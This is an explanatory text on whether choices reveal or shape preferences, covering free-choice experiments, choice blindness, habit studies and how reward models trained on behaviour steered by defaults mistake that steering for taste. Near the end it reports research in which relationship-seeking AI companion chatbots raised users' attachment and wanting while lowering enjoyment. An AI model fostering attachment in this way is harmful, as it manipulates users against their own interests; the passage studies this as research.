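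Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment 10,000 times, each time with ten participants whose true preferences stayed fixed. The simulated participants rated 80 items, chose between pairs of items with equal ratings, and rated the items again. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items spread apart. They hardly spread after easy choices between a liked and a disliked item, because the first ratings had already made clear which item the person preferred. After choices between two attractive items, the spread came mostly from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and after choices between two unattractive ones, mostly from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Dissonance theory predicts every part of this pattern, but the pattern appeared here without any change in preferences, so finding it in real people does little to support the theory.

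Error in the first ratings increases the spread by hiding real differences between the paired items, but error in the choice or the second ratings obscures those differences again, so more error does not always mean more spread. The size of the artifact therefore varies between experiments, and a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

### A mistake in the proof

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the spread is always positive when preferences are fixed. This is too strong, as a more general version of the example shows. Let g be the true gap between the two items, D the gap between their first ratings in the same direction, and p the probability of picking the better item. Picking the better item gives an average spread of g − D, and picking the worse one gives the negative of that, so

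expected spread = (2p − 1) × (g − D)

With g = 1, D = 0 and p = 0.8, this is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, as before. Suppose instead that the worker first rated coffee 8 and tea 6. Those ratings exaggerated the gap, so D = 2 and the expected spread is 0.6 × (1 − 2) = −0.6. Her later ratings will make it look as if choosing had made her like the two drinks more equally.

*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) identified the mistake in Chen and Risen's proof. The proof assumes that if two items' first ratings differ by 2, their second ratings will also differ by 2 on average. But when researchers select pairs with a large gap in ratings, they include some whose gap is large only because of error, and those gaps shrink the second time. Alós-Ferrer and Shi built a model that satisfies all of Chen and Risen's assumptions and still gives a negative spread.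 In it, one item is truly worth 1, 2 or 3 and the other 2, 3 or 4. If a fifth of ratings are a point too high, a fifth are a point too low, and people choose against their preferences 10% of the time, pairs with first ratings 2 points apart have an expected spread of −0.2.

They also proved that when the first ratings are equal, the spread must be positive unless people are truly indifferent between the two options in every such pair. This result covers the example in the table, so the objection holds for the pairs that researchers have used most.

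Alós-Ferrer and Shi accept that the free-choice experiment is flawed, but they think its results are still useful evidence. They argue that if the artifact can be positive or negative, and experiments nearly always find a positive spread, then something else must be contributing, probably a real effect of choosing. This argument has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. Experimenters inspired by dissonance theory preferred close pairs because they expected those to produce the most dissonance, and the artifact tends to be positive for close pairs. Journals may also have passed over negative results. Measuring the artifact would be a better way to settle the question.

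### Choosing after the second rating

Chen and Risen did this by changing the order of the steps. One group ranked the items, chose, and ranked them again. The other group ranked them twice before choosing. A choice can't affect a ranking that came before it, so any spread in the second group must come from what the choice reveals. Subtracting it from the first group's spread leaves the effect of choosing. In the worked example, the second group would show a spread of 0.6. If the first group showed 0.9, the effect of choosing would be 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

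In the first experiment, 80 students at the University of Chicago ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Some chose after the first ranking and others after the second. Among students who chose after the first, the two prints moved apart by 2.20 ranks. Among those who chose after the second, the prints had already moved apart by 1.75 ranks before the choice. The two figures did not differ reliably. The students in the second group couldn't have been preparing for their choice, since they did not know which two prints they would face.

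Chen and Risen then analyzed the same data in the older way, comparing the 28 students who had chosen early and picked their 7th-ranked print with all 40 students in the other group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046), and earlier researchers would have reported it as an effect of choosing.

The first experiment may have been a poor test of dissonance, because each student made 12 choices and expected to receive only one of the chosen posters. In the second, 100 students made a single choice before the second ranking and knew they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 ranks for those who made the critical choice early and 0.94 for those who made it at the end. Taken at face value, these results mean that choosing caused about half of the spread, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

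The subtraction works only if early and late choices carry the same information about taste. Ranking the prints a second time might lead people to choose in line with the new ranking, which would increase the control group's spread and hide part of the real effect. Chen and Risen found little sign of this, as 13% of the early choosers and 10% of the late choosers picked a print they placed lower in the second ranking. Delay is a bigger problem. Sharot and colleagues (2012) used the method to test whether the effect of a choice lasts three years, with control choices made three years after the first ratings. Izuma and Murayama object that nobody knows how much noisier people's choices become over that time, so the subtraction may remove too much or too little.

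### Taking taste out of the choice

Another repair is to use a blind choice, in which people pick without knowing what the options are. Sharot and colleagues (2010) told participants that two vacation destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one. The screen actually showed strings of nonsense letters for two milliseconds. The researchers then told participants which destination they had "chosen", and participants later rated it higher than before. Ratings did not rise for destinations that participants knew a computer had picked for them. Prior taste can't explain the rise, because it could not have guided the choice.

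A blind choice has little in common with an ordinary one. A participant guessing at invisible words doesn't think about what each option would be like, as a worker choosing between coffee and tea does. A small effect of guessing may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of ordering a drink. Measuring the result can also go wrong. When Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) repeated their work with blind choices, they tested the children's new preferences with another blind choice, which can't reveal a preference. They tested the monkeys with ten ordinary choices, any of which might have changed the monkeys' preferences further.

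Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2012) had people make real choices, but never between the two items of interest. They took two items a person had rated equally, a and b, and paired a with something she liked more and b with something she liked less. She would normally reject a and choose b, and the researchers could then see whether she came to rate b above a. They call this implicit choice. Its weakness is that people sometimes pick a over the item they had rated higher. If the researchers drop them from the analysis, the artifact returns, because the people who remain are those who really did like a less or b more.

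The researchers therefore ran a second analysis that included everyone and counted a as rejected and b as chosen, whatever people had actually picked. The ratings still spread apart, and prior taste can't explain this result because it no longer affects which item counts as chosen. But the analysis counts some chosen items as rejected and some rejected items as chosen, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

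### How much of the effect is left

Izuma and Murayama pooled the four studies they considered well controlled: the two experiments with art prints, the study of blind vacation choices, and a brain-imaging study that used the rate-rate-choose control. The average effect was d = 0.26 (0.10 to 0.42), less than half the earlier 0.61. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled 43 studies that used some correction for the artifact, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an effect of d = 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that publication bias accounts for it.

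The two estimates are compatible, since 0.40 lies inside the wide interval around 0.26, but the larger one deserves more weight. An effect of 0.40 means that the average person who has made a choice shows more spread than about 66% of people in the control condition, compared with 73% for the old estimate of 0.61. However, each of the corrections has a weakness, and pooling many studies that share a weakness does not remove it.

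These experiments nearly always used items that people liked about equally. They show that choosing between such items can modestly increase the difference in how much people like them. In the second experiment with art prints, choosing added one rank in a list of 15. The experiments don't show that a single order could make a worker who clearly prefers tea prefer coffee. If the effect matters in the drinks log, it is most likely to matter for workers who were nearly indifferent when the app arrived and took coffee because it was at the top of the screen.

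### Changes that come before the choice

Brehm's design doesn't show when the ratings change. To find out, Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, had 178 people rate 100 snack foods on a 100-point scale, choose between 50 pairs, and rate all the snacks again. Two of the three groups also rated both snacks in a pair while deciding between them. In one of these groups, people moved two sliders and then clicked on the snack they wanted. By the time they clicked, the gap between the chosen and rejected snacks' ratings had grown by 4.0 points since the first ratings. In the other, the snack with the higher slider counted as the choice, and the gap had grown by 6.5 points. When people rated the snacks one at a time at the end, the gap was only about 2 points wider than in the first ratings in every group.

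Lee and Holyoak interpret this as value refinement. In their account, people start with only a rough idea of how much they like each snack. A close choice gives them a reason to think harder, which moves their ratings apart and makes the decision easier. Much of that difference fades afterward. People also chose faster and more confidently when their ratings moved further apart during the decision, which supports this interpretation.

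On this account, choosing is closer to preference discovery than to acquiring a taste. A worker who stops to compare coffee with tea may realize that she has always liked coffee a little more. Like any discovery, this counts as an induced preference even though her taste stays the same. The rate-rate-choose control doesn't separate a new taste from better knowledge of an old one, because only the people who choose early have thought about the pair before they rate it again. Either could explain the 0.3 points left over in the worked example.

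The timing is less certain than the averages suggest. Lee and Holyoak point out that people may have made up their minds first and then set the sliders to match, or exaggerated the gap between the sliders to make their choice clear. Random error is also a problem for the figure of 6.5. The higher slider defined the choice, so any error in the sliders helped decide which snack counted as chosen. That error would inflate the spread during the choice and disappear by the final rating, just as a real but temporary effect would. This problem affects the group that clicked on a picture less, so its smaller figure of 4.0 is more reliable. Lee and Holyoak also compared their data with simulations of people whose preferences never change, and concluded that error alone could not produce the whole pattern.

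### Secretly swapped choices

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 participants, mostly students, 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, participants then took the photograph and explained why they preferred that face. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even counting reports from participants who said only at the end that something had seemed odd. For the other swaps, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness, and Wu's annotators showed it too.

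The participants then went through all the pairs again, this time without any swaps. They repeated their original choice in 93.3% of trials when they had received the face they chose, but in only 56.6% when the faces had been swapped. At the end, they also rated every face separately on a 10-point scale. They rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other face in the pair if there had been no swap, and 0.2 points higher if there had been one.

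This design answers Chen and Risen's objection because the participant's taste no longer determines which face counts as chosen. She received her own choice in a random half of the six trials and the other face in the rest, so she was equally likely to receive the left or the right face, whichever she preferred. Johansson and colleagues regrouped the trials by the side of the face she had been led to believe she chose. She later rated the left face 0.9 points above the right if she had been led to believe she chose the left, and 0.1 points below it if she had been led to believe she chose the right. Prior taste should be the same on average in both groups, so the 1-point difference (d = 0.73) must come from what happened after the choice.

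The 56.6% figure includes swaps that people noticed. When participants didn't notice the swap, they repeated their original choice only 43.8% of the time, so more often than not they now chose the face they had first rejected. This lower figure is more striking but less trustworthy, because people probably overlook a swap more easily when they had no strong preference, and they would then also be more likely to change their minds without any swap. Looking only at unnoticed swaps therefore makes it harder to separate the effect of the swap from that of prior preference.

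A participant who explains her choice also looks at the face for longer, so the mere-exposure effect could be at work. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues had some participants look at the rejected face for ten seconds without presenting it as their choice. These participants repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had experienced a swap, so looking longer does not explain the whole effect. Swapping also had a smaller effect in the second experiment, a drop of about 22 percentage points instead of 37. Participants in the first experiment had rated the faces just after each swap, which may have helped to establish the new preference, but those in the second did not.

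The effect looks much larger than in the corrected free-choice experiments, but the comparisons differ. The free-choice experiments compared people who had chosen with people who had not yet chosen. Johansson and colleagues compared people who believed they had chosen one face with people who believed they had chosen the other, so any boost to the face people believed they had chosen counts twice, once in each group. Johansson's participants also had to justify the choice aloud.

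Johansson and colleagues conclude that believing one has made a choice changes preference more than the act of choosing does. The blind choices of vacations fit this too, since those participants only thought they had chosen. They also favor self-perception over dissonance as the explanation, partly because in another of their studies, people's pupils, which widen with surprise or mental effort, did not widen after unnoticed swaps. In the drinks app, then, a worker's liking could shift even if she never weighed coffee against tea. If the app fills in coffee by default and later lists it under "your favorites", she may think she chose it.

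### Swapped political answers a week later

People are easy to mislead about which stranger's face they picked, because few care much about the choice. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes experiments with opinions that people might be expected to know. In two of them, with 140 and 232 participants, people marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements. They then went over four of their answers with the experimenter, but the tablet had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer, and they corrected half of the altered ones, almost always believing they had made the mistake themselves.

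Participants who accepted an altered answer later moved toward it. Among those who had also explained the answer, the shift was 30 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale after five minutes, and 22 millimeters after a week. In a statistical model of both experiments, accepting an altered answer produced an estimated shift of 16.6 millimeters, and explaining it added 9.8. Longer explanations had no more effect than short ones. This differs a little from the self-persuasion that may explain the tuition-fee essays, in which more arguments should persuade more.

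The size of these shifts is uncertain because they were measured only in people who accepted the altered answer, and whether someone accepts it depends partly on what she already thought. Someone who marked 80 by accident but really meant 50 is less likely to object when the tablet shows 25, and her next answer will be lower than 80 in any case. Comparing everyone who saw an altered answer, including those who corrected it, with everyone who did not would avoid this problem, although it would give a smaller number. The estimate of the extra effect of explaining is somewhat more reliable, because the experimenters decided who had to explain. But people who had to explain also corrected more answers (54.5% against 44.6%), so the two groups that remained were not quite alike.

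The effect does not always spread to broader judgments. Before a Swedish general election, Strandberg and colleagues altered voters' survey answers so that their totals favored the coalition they opposed. Of these voters, 92% accepted the total as their own, and 45% moved their voting intention toward that coalition. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the researchers altered people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as trustworthiness to make the ratings look more moderate. Most participants then explained why they were so open-minded, but their overall ratings of the candidates did not differ from a control group's. Likewise, a worker could accept that she "chose" a particular latte last Tuesday without liking coffee any more in general.

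### Sorting people by their choices in a log

The artifact in Brehm's experiment can also appear in the drinks log. Suppose the company asked workers to rate both drinks before the launch, and the team now looks at those who gave both a 7. Half of them actually like coffee one point more than tea, and the other half like tea one point more. On the first day, each worker has an 80% chance of ordering the drink she actually prefers. Six months later, the team groups these workers by their first order and asks for new ratings. In both groups, workers rate the drink they ordered first 0.6 points above the other on average.

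Nobody's liking changed. The workers already differed in a way their first ratings didn't capture, and the first order sorted them by that difference. This makes it look as if the order sent two identical groups in opposite directions. A reward model fitted to later choices would detect that earlier difference.

The same problem arises whenever the team uses choices to decide whom to compare. For example, if it studies only the workers who kept ordering coffee after the discount ended, it leaves out the people who never liked coffee much, just as the older experiments left out those who picked the lower-rated item. Even if a choice changes what a person likes, it is always evidence of what she liked before. To estimate the change, the team has to subtract the spread found among people who had not yet chosen, or group the workers by something their tastes did not determine, such as which drink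 the app randomly listed first.

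## What repeated behavior leaves behind

A year of discounts gets a worker to order coffee hundreds of times, but the experiments on essays and choices mostly measured the effect of doing something once. Repetition can also form a habit, so she may keep ordering after the discount ends even if she likes coffee no more than before. The best evidence on how large the lasting effects of repetition are comes from field experiments in which researchers paid people to do something for a few weeks and then stopped paying.

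### Habit as a response to a cue

In psychology, a habit is a link between a cue and an act. Wood and Rünger (2016) explain in *Psychology of Habit* that the cue can be a place, another person or the previous step in a routine. They add that a habit, by definition, responds little to short-term changes in what the person wants or what the act gets her. Habits usually begin with a goal. A worker makes coffee to wake up, and each repetition slightly strengthens the link between seeing the machine and pressing the button. Eventually, seeing the machine is enough to bring the act to mind, and she often carries it out without deciding to.

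One of the experiments they review took place in a local cinema, where researchers gave people stale popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more than people with a weak habit, even when they disliked it. When the researchers showed music videos in a campus meeting room instead, people with the same strong habit ate little. The change of room revealed that they had not come to like stale popcorn, so someone who had only the cinema's records would have got their preferences wrong.

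Habit also affects how much a choice reveals about the option a person turned down. Wood and Rünger describe a study in which people with strong habits of cycling or driving looked up less information and considered fewer alternatives before choosing how to travel. A worker who orders her usual coffee may not have thought about tea, yet the Bradley-Terry formula treats her order as the result of comparing the two.

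Asking the worker may not correct the mistake. People tend to infer from how often they do something that they intended to do it, much as Bem's self-perception theory would predict. A worker who has ordered coffee every morning for a year may therefore report that she prefers it, even though she has no better evidence than the team does.

### Habit as a stock of past consumption

Economists use the word more broadly. In the model that Becker and Murphy (1988) set out in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, a person's satisfaction today depends on what she consumes today and on a stock, S, that her past consumption has built up. They work in continuous time, but a version in weekly steps is easier to follow:

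S(t+1) = (1 − d) × S(t) + c(t)

Here c(t) is the number of cups she drinks in week t, and d is the share of the stock that fades each week. Coffee is habit-forming for her if drinking more now leads her to drink more later. Becker and Murphy call this adjacent complementarity. For it to hold, a larger stock must make another cup more attractive, but that is not enough, because a person who looks ahead also counts what today's cup will do to her future. If coffee has no effect on her earnings, the condition near a steady level of consumption is

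(σ + 2δ) × U_cS > −U_SS

U_cS measures how much a larger stock raises the value of another cup, and −U_SS measures how quickly additions to the stock become less beneficial or more harmful. The other two terms are her impatience (σ) and the rate at which the stock fades (δ, the continuous version of d). A more impatient person meets the condition more easily because she gives less weight to later consequences.

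Suppose that half the stock, S, fades each week and that a worker drinks 1 + 0.25 × S cups a week. Her stock is usually 4, so she drinks 2 cups a week, replacing the half that fades. The app then offers a discount that adds 2 cups a week for four weeks.

| Week | Discount | Stock at start of week | Cups | Cups above usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
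| 2 | Yes | 6.00 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | Yes | 8.63 | 5.16 | 3.16 |
| 5 | No | 9.47 | 3.37 | 1.37 |
| 9 | No | 5.73 | 2.43 | 0.43 |
| 13 | No | 4.55 | 2.14 | 0.14 |

In week 5, the price is back to normal, but she still drinks 1.37 cups more than she used to. The excess then shrinks each week to 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the previous week's amount, so it halves about every two and a half weeks.

That rate depends on how strongly she responds to the stock as well as on how fast the stock fades. If each unit of stock added 0.48 cups instead of 0.25, the excess would shrink by only 2% each week and take about 34 weeks to halve. Half of the stock would still fade every week, but her extra cups would almost replace it. So the discount can have a long-lasting effect even if the stock fades quickly, as long as she keeps drinking coffee.

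If each unit added more than 0.5 cups, any excess would grow. Becker and Murphy call such a starting level an unstable steady state and use it to explain how a temporary event can leave someone permanently addicted. One of their examples is a soldier who starts using heroin under the stress of the Vietnam War, although they note that most veterans addicted there stopped after coming home.

The fixed rule of 1 + 0.25 × S is a simplification, because Becker and Murphy's consumers plan ahead. They respond more to a permanent discount than to a temporary one. They also drink more now if they expect coffee to be cheap later, because a larger stock will then be worth having. Consumers who ignore the future would not react until the price changed.

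Becker and Murphy call preferences in their model stable because the worker's satisfaction always depends in the same way on coffee, other goods and the stock, and only the stock changes. But if preference means her disposition to rank coffee above tea today, the discount has changed it. The model also doesn't specify what the stock consists of. It could be a trained palate, a mug in the cupboard, or friends at the coffee machine. Economists who report habit formation have usually shown only that past consumption raised present consumption, which may have happened for any of the reasons Chapman and Gneezy distinguish.

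### Paying people to go to the gym

Gyms are convenient for studying habits because entry records show who came and when. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, ran their first experiment with 120 students at the University of Chicago, who all received a handout on the benefits of exercise. One group had nothing more to do. A second group earned $25 for going to the gym once within a week. A third earned the same $25 and then another $100 for going eight more times in four weeks.

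Students in the third group went 0.60 times a week before the experiment and 1.24 times a week in the seven weeks after the payments ended. Attendance rose only from 0.70 to 0.76 in the group that had to go once, and fell from 0.59 to 0.56 in the control group. A second experiment in San Diego paid every participant $175, so extra income could not explain a difference between the groups. Participants who had to make eight visits in a month went from 0.52 to 1.46 visits a week, while the control group went from 0.81 to 1.10. Subtracting the control group's change gives an effect of 0.67 visits a week in Chicago and 0.65 in San Diego.

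The effect came from students who had previously gone less than once a week. In San Diego, their average rose from 0.20 visits a week to 1.41. Visits by similar students in the control group also rose, from 0.25 to 0.56, as expected when people are selected for low earlier counts that were partly due to chance. Subtracting the control group's rise leaves an effect of about 0.89 visits a week. Students who already went regularly did not increase their visits. In San Diego, their visits fell by 0.20 a week while visits by regulars in the control group rose by 0.24, as the overjustification effect would predict. But the paid group had only 11 regulars, so the difference could easily be chance.

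Attendance did not measurably decline during the seven weeks of follow-up in Chicago or the thirteen in San Diego. This rules out a very rapid fade, but both sets of records ended with the academic year.

Attendance changed little among students who had to go only once, which suggests that the lasting increase did not come from finding the locker room or from discovering in a single hour that exercise is fun. Eight visits could still have taught students something that one could not, such as how exercise feels once they are fitter. They could also have made the trip easier or created a taste for exercise. Attendance records alone can't separate these explanations, so the experiment shows that the increase lasted but not whether students' liking for exercise changed.

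Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, repeated the experiment at Berkeley and followed people for longer. Their final sample was 111 students and staff who had said they did not regularly go to any gym. Everyone could earn $25 for a first visit, and about half could then earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks. The $100 offer added 1.45 visits a week while it lasted. Over the next eight weeks, attendance compared with before the offer was still 0.19 visits a week higher in the $100 group than in the control group. After the four-week winter break, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

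Acland and Levy considered whether people had learned the true benefits of exercise or made friends at the gym, but noted that one might expect either effect to outlast four weeks away. An acquired taste might also be expected to last, so the quick fade counts against that explanation too. It fits better with a routine tied to the autumn timetable, or with a stock of habit that runs down without repetition.

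Even the small effect before the break may not be real. März (2019), in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, showed that Acland and Levy had misreported estimates behind a central result, and reported that the correct estimates do not confirm a habit effect. This also undermines Acland and Levy's conclusion that participants had failed to foresee their new habit, because participants may not have formed one.

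A study of office workers is a closer match for the drinks app. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, studied 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company with its own gym. For four weeks, some of them could earn $10 a visit for up to three visits a week. The payments added 0.56 visits a week while they lasted. Among workers who received no further offer, the increase fell to 0.11 visits a week over the next two months, and their attendance did not differ reliably from the control group's over the rest of the year.

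That average combines different results for existing gym members and non-members. Members who got only the payments soon returned to their old pattern. Among non-members, the share who went to the gym in a typical week was still 3 to 4 percentage points higher than in the control group late in the year, about a quarter of the increase during the payments. Non-members had to find out what the gym was like and go through the process of joining. Having done either could explain this result without any change in how much they enjoy exercise. Being members may also have kept them going, because the company deducted the fee from their pay until they canceled.

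| Experiment | Extra visits a week while paid | Extra visits a week in the following two months or so | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Gneezy, Chicago | 1.50 | 0.64 | 43% |
| Acland and Levy | 1.45 | 0.19 (disputed) | 13% |
| Royer and colleagues, payment only | 0.56 | 0.11 | 20% |

The figures for Chicago come from Acland and Levy's reanalysis, which compares students who had to go to the gym repeatedly with those who had to go once. Royer and her colleagues had the largest sample and followed people for a full year, so their result deserves the most weight. If the same shares applied to a month-long discount that added two cups of coffee a week, people would still drink about 0.3 to 0.9 extra cups a week over the next two months, and perhaps none by the following season.

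A year of discounts might have a more lasting effect than a month of payments. Acland and Levy cite a study in which people took from 18 to 254 days to form various habits, so a month may be too short for many of them. Another part of the company experiment is consistent with this. When the payments ended, Royer and colleagues offered about half of the paid workers a contract to stake their own money on never going more than 14 days without a visit during the next two months. Only 12% accepted, yet the whole group that received the offer, including those who declined, went to the gym about 25% more than the control group over the rest of the year. In the version published in 2015, Royer and colleagues still found a difference several years later. The extra two months may have built a habit that one month could not, or the offer may have taught people to make similar commitments on their own,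 and either could happen without people liking exercise more.

### Brands that people take with them

Some effects of past experience last much longer than those of a month at the gym. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010) studied Americans who had moved between regions where different brands of the same packaged goods sell best. After moving, a shopper sees the same prices, shelves and advertisements as her new neighbors. If she still buys more of her old region's leading brands than they do, her past is a likely reason.

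Suppose a coffee brand has 60% of the market in one region and 30% in another. If people who moved from the first region to the second buy it 45% of the time, they are 15 points above their new neighbors, even though the local stores treat everyone alike. Bronnenberg and his co-authors use such comparisons between people with different histories to estimate that brand preferences explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares. According to the abstract of another version of *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, experiences from 50 years earlier still have a significant effect on what people buy.

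This is strong evidence that a person's surroundings can shape her choices for decades, but weaker evidence about the effect of her own purchases. Someone who grows up in a region sees its advertising and the brands in its kitchens, as well as buying brands herself. In their slides, Bronnenberg and colleagues list habit, learning, advertising and peer effects as possible sources of brand preferences. People also weren't assigned to move at random, so those who moved may have differed from those who stayed. The study shows that brand choices persist, and lower effort is an unlikely explanation because two brands on the same shelf are equally easy to buy. It doesn't establish whether the migrants enjoy their old brand more or just buy it out of habit.

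The stock model helps explain the difference between 50 years and one winter break. Someone who moves can keep buying her old brand every week, renewing the stock with each purchase, whereas the Berkeley gym-goers stopped completely for a month. Each gym visit also takes an hour and some discomfort, which gives people a reason to stop that a shopper choosing between two similar jars doesn't have. Ordering coffee from an app is more like buying a familiar brand than exercising, so the gym results may understate how long the effects of a year of promotion could last.

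### Feeds and AI companions

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid people to spend less time on social media on their phones for about three weeks. In the weeks after the payments ended, these people still used it less than the control group, although the difference shrank. In the stock model, this means part of their stock had run down. The apps may have become less enjoyable, but it is equally possible that people had lost the reflex of opening them.

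An effect can also persist because of what a person's account has stored. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of the social network X to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made some of users' political opinions more conservative, but switching to the chronological feed did not reverse this. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so those activists' posts could still appear in their feeds.

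The drinks app could work the same way. If it saves a worker's usual order and offers a button to repeat it, a promotion in March will still affect what she sees in September, even after the promotion ends. A team that saw her orders continue could mistake the effect of a saved setting for a lasting preference.

Studies of AI companions have come closer to measuring liking itself. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, randomly assigned people to chatbots they had adjusted to be more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, people came to like conversations with the relationship-seeking chatbots less than they had at first, but they showed more signs of wanting them, including attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in the future.

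Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, and four weeks is a short time. But if the pattern holds, a reward model trained on return visits would score the relationship-seeking chatbot higher as the month went on, while one trained on users' ratings of how enjoyable each conversation was would score it lower.

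## What a reward model records when behavior has been steered

A person can pick the same option again because she has come to like it, because it has become routine, or because a setting was saved. Standard reward model training leaves out everything she did before the choice, so the model raises the option's score just as it would if she had preferred it all along.

### A default that creates a preference

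To fit a reward model, engineers look for the scores that make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sum covers every recorded comparison, and σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Each comparison enters the loss only through the scores of the option the person chose and the option she rejected. The loss doesn't depend on who she was, when she chose or what she had used the day before. If her past behavior made the choice more likely, fitting can account for that only by changing the scores.

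Suppose the users of an app have no preference between two drinks, A and B, but whichever one they used last gains 1.0 in utility. The app fills in their first order by default, giving A to a random 90% of them and B to the rest, and everyone accepts. For the second order, it offers both drinks with no default. Users who had A choose it again with probability σ(1), or 0.731. Users who had B switch to A with probability σ(−1), or 0.269. A's share of the free choices is

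0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.685

and the gap in scores that produces this share is ln(0.685/0.315), or 0.78.

| Default on the first order | Share choosing A on the second | Fitted gap (A minus B) | Gap before the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A | 68.5% | +0.78 | 0 |
| Half A, half B | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% B | 31.5% | −0.78 | 0 |

The people are the same in every row, but the reward model assigns them a clear preference for A, a clear preference for B, or no preference, depending on the default.

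If the company trusts the score of 0.78 and makes A the default for everyone, 73.1% of users will choose A at the next free choice, and the refitted gap will be 1.0. The company could easily take this as confirmation that people like A. If it drops the default instead, A's share falls to 58.5% at the second free choice and 53.9% at the third, because each free choice changes which drink some people used last. The score therefore also depends on how soon after the default the team collects its data.

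So far, the training data have included only free choices. If the team can't tell which orders were defaults and trains on both orders from each user, A's share is 79.2% and the gap rises to 1.34.

Now suppose a different group of users has always preferred A by 0.78, whatever they drank last. They also choose A 68.5% of the time, so the loss and the fitted scores are the same as before. A record of each person's first drink would separate the two groups. In the original group, 73.1% of those who started with A choose A, compared with 26.9% of those who started with B. In the new group, the figure is 68.5% whichever drink they started with. This comparison works because the app assigned the first drink at random. If users had picked it themselves, lasting differences in taste could produce a similar split.

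### What the score does estimate

The model in this example correctly predicts what people would choose today. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out three conditions under which a gap in rewards has a causal meaning. The recorded choice must be the one the person would make between those two options. The options people see must be unrelated to what they would choose, apart from anything the team has measured and adjusted for. And every comparison must have some chance of appearing. The free choices in the example meet all three conditions, and the fitted gap is still 0.78. The conditions allow the team to estimate what people choose when the app offers them both drinks, but they don't remove the effect of the default from those choices. To call 0.78 a prior preference, the team would also have to assume that earlier behavior had no effect.

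Real logs often also break the second condition. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask a chatbot more specialized questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. A drinks app that puts coffee first for people who have ordered it before creates a similar problem, because past orders affect both what a worker sees and what she picks. Showing the drinks in random order would solve that problem, but any liking or habit that her past orders created would still be part of her score.

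Inverse propensity scoring is a standard way for designers of recommender systems to correct for the influence of what people see. It weights each observation by one divided by the probability of observing it. If an app showed tea to only one worker in ten, each response to tea would count ten times. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, describe this as a remedy for unrepresentative data, in which a missing click may only mean that the user never saw the item. But in the default example, everyone sees both drinks at the free choice, so all the weights are equal and the gap stays at 0.78. Because weighting only corrects for which choices were logged, it can't undo the effect of earlier exposure on the people choosing.

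Ratings that people give after using a product can be steered too. Adomavicius and colleagues review experiments in which researchers artificially raised or lowered the predicted rating that the system displayed. After trying the item, users gave ratings that shifted in the same direction. Adomavicius and colleagues call this preference pollution, because the system then trains on the ratings as if they were independent evidence of taste.

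### Why more data and better accuracy do not help

With 10,000 free choices, the 95% confidence interval around the gap of 0.78 runs from about 0.73 to 0.82. With a million, it narrows to between 0.77 and 0.78. The extra data make the estimate more precise but no closer to the zero gap that existed before the default.

The same is true of any influence on choices that the model doesn't include. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) restates a 2024 theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which shows that even with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model averages over hidden context (unrecorded factors that affect people's choices). It ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats one drawn at random from the full set. In the default example, the hidden context is the last drink. If comparing an option with itself counts as a tie, A's Borda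 count is (0.5 + 0.685)/2, or 0.59, and B's is 0.41. The model will rank A first however many users the team adds, as long as the same default has steered them.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out how a partial influence would enter the scores. Their concern is that distressing work might change what annotators prefer. They present no data on whether it does, but their formula applies to any influence that pushes choices in one direction:

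change in gap = logit(p + f × δ) − logit(p)

Here p is the probability of choosing A without the influence, f is the share of choices the influence affects, and δ is how much it raises the probability of A in those choices. The logit of a probability q is ln(q/(1 − q)). If the influence affects 20% of choices and raises the probability of A in them by 15 percentage points, A's overall share rises from 50% to 53% and the gap rises by 0.12.

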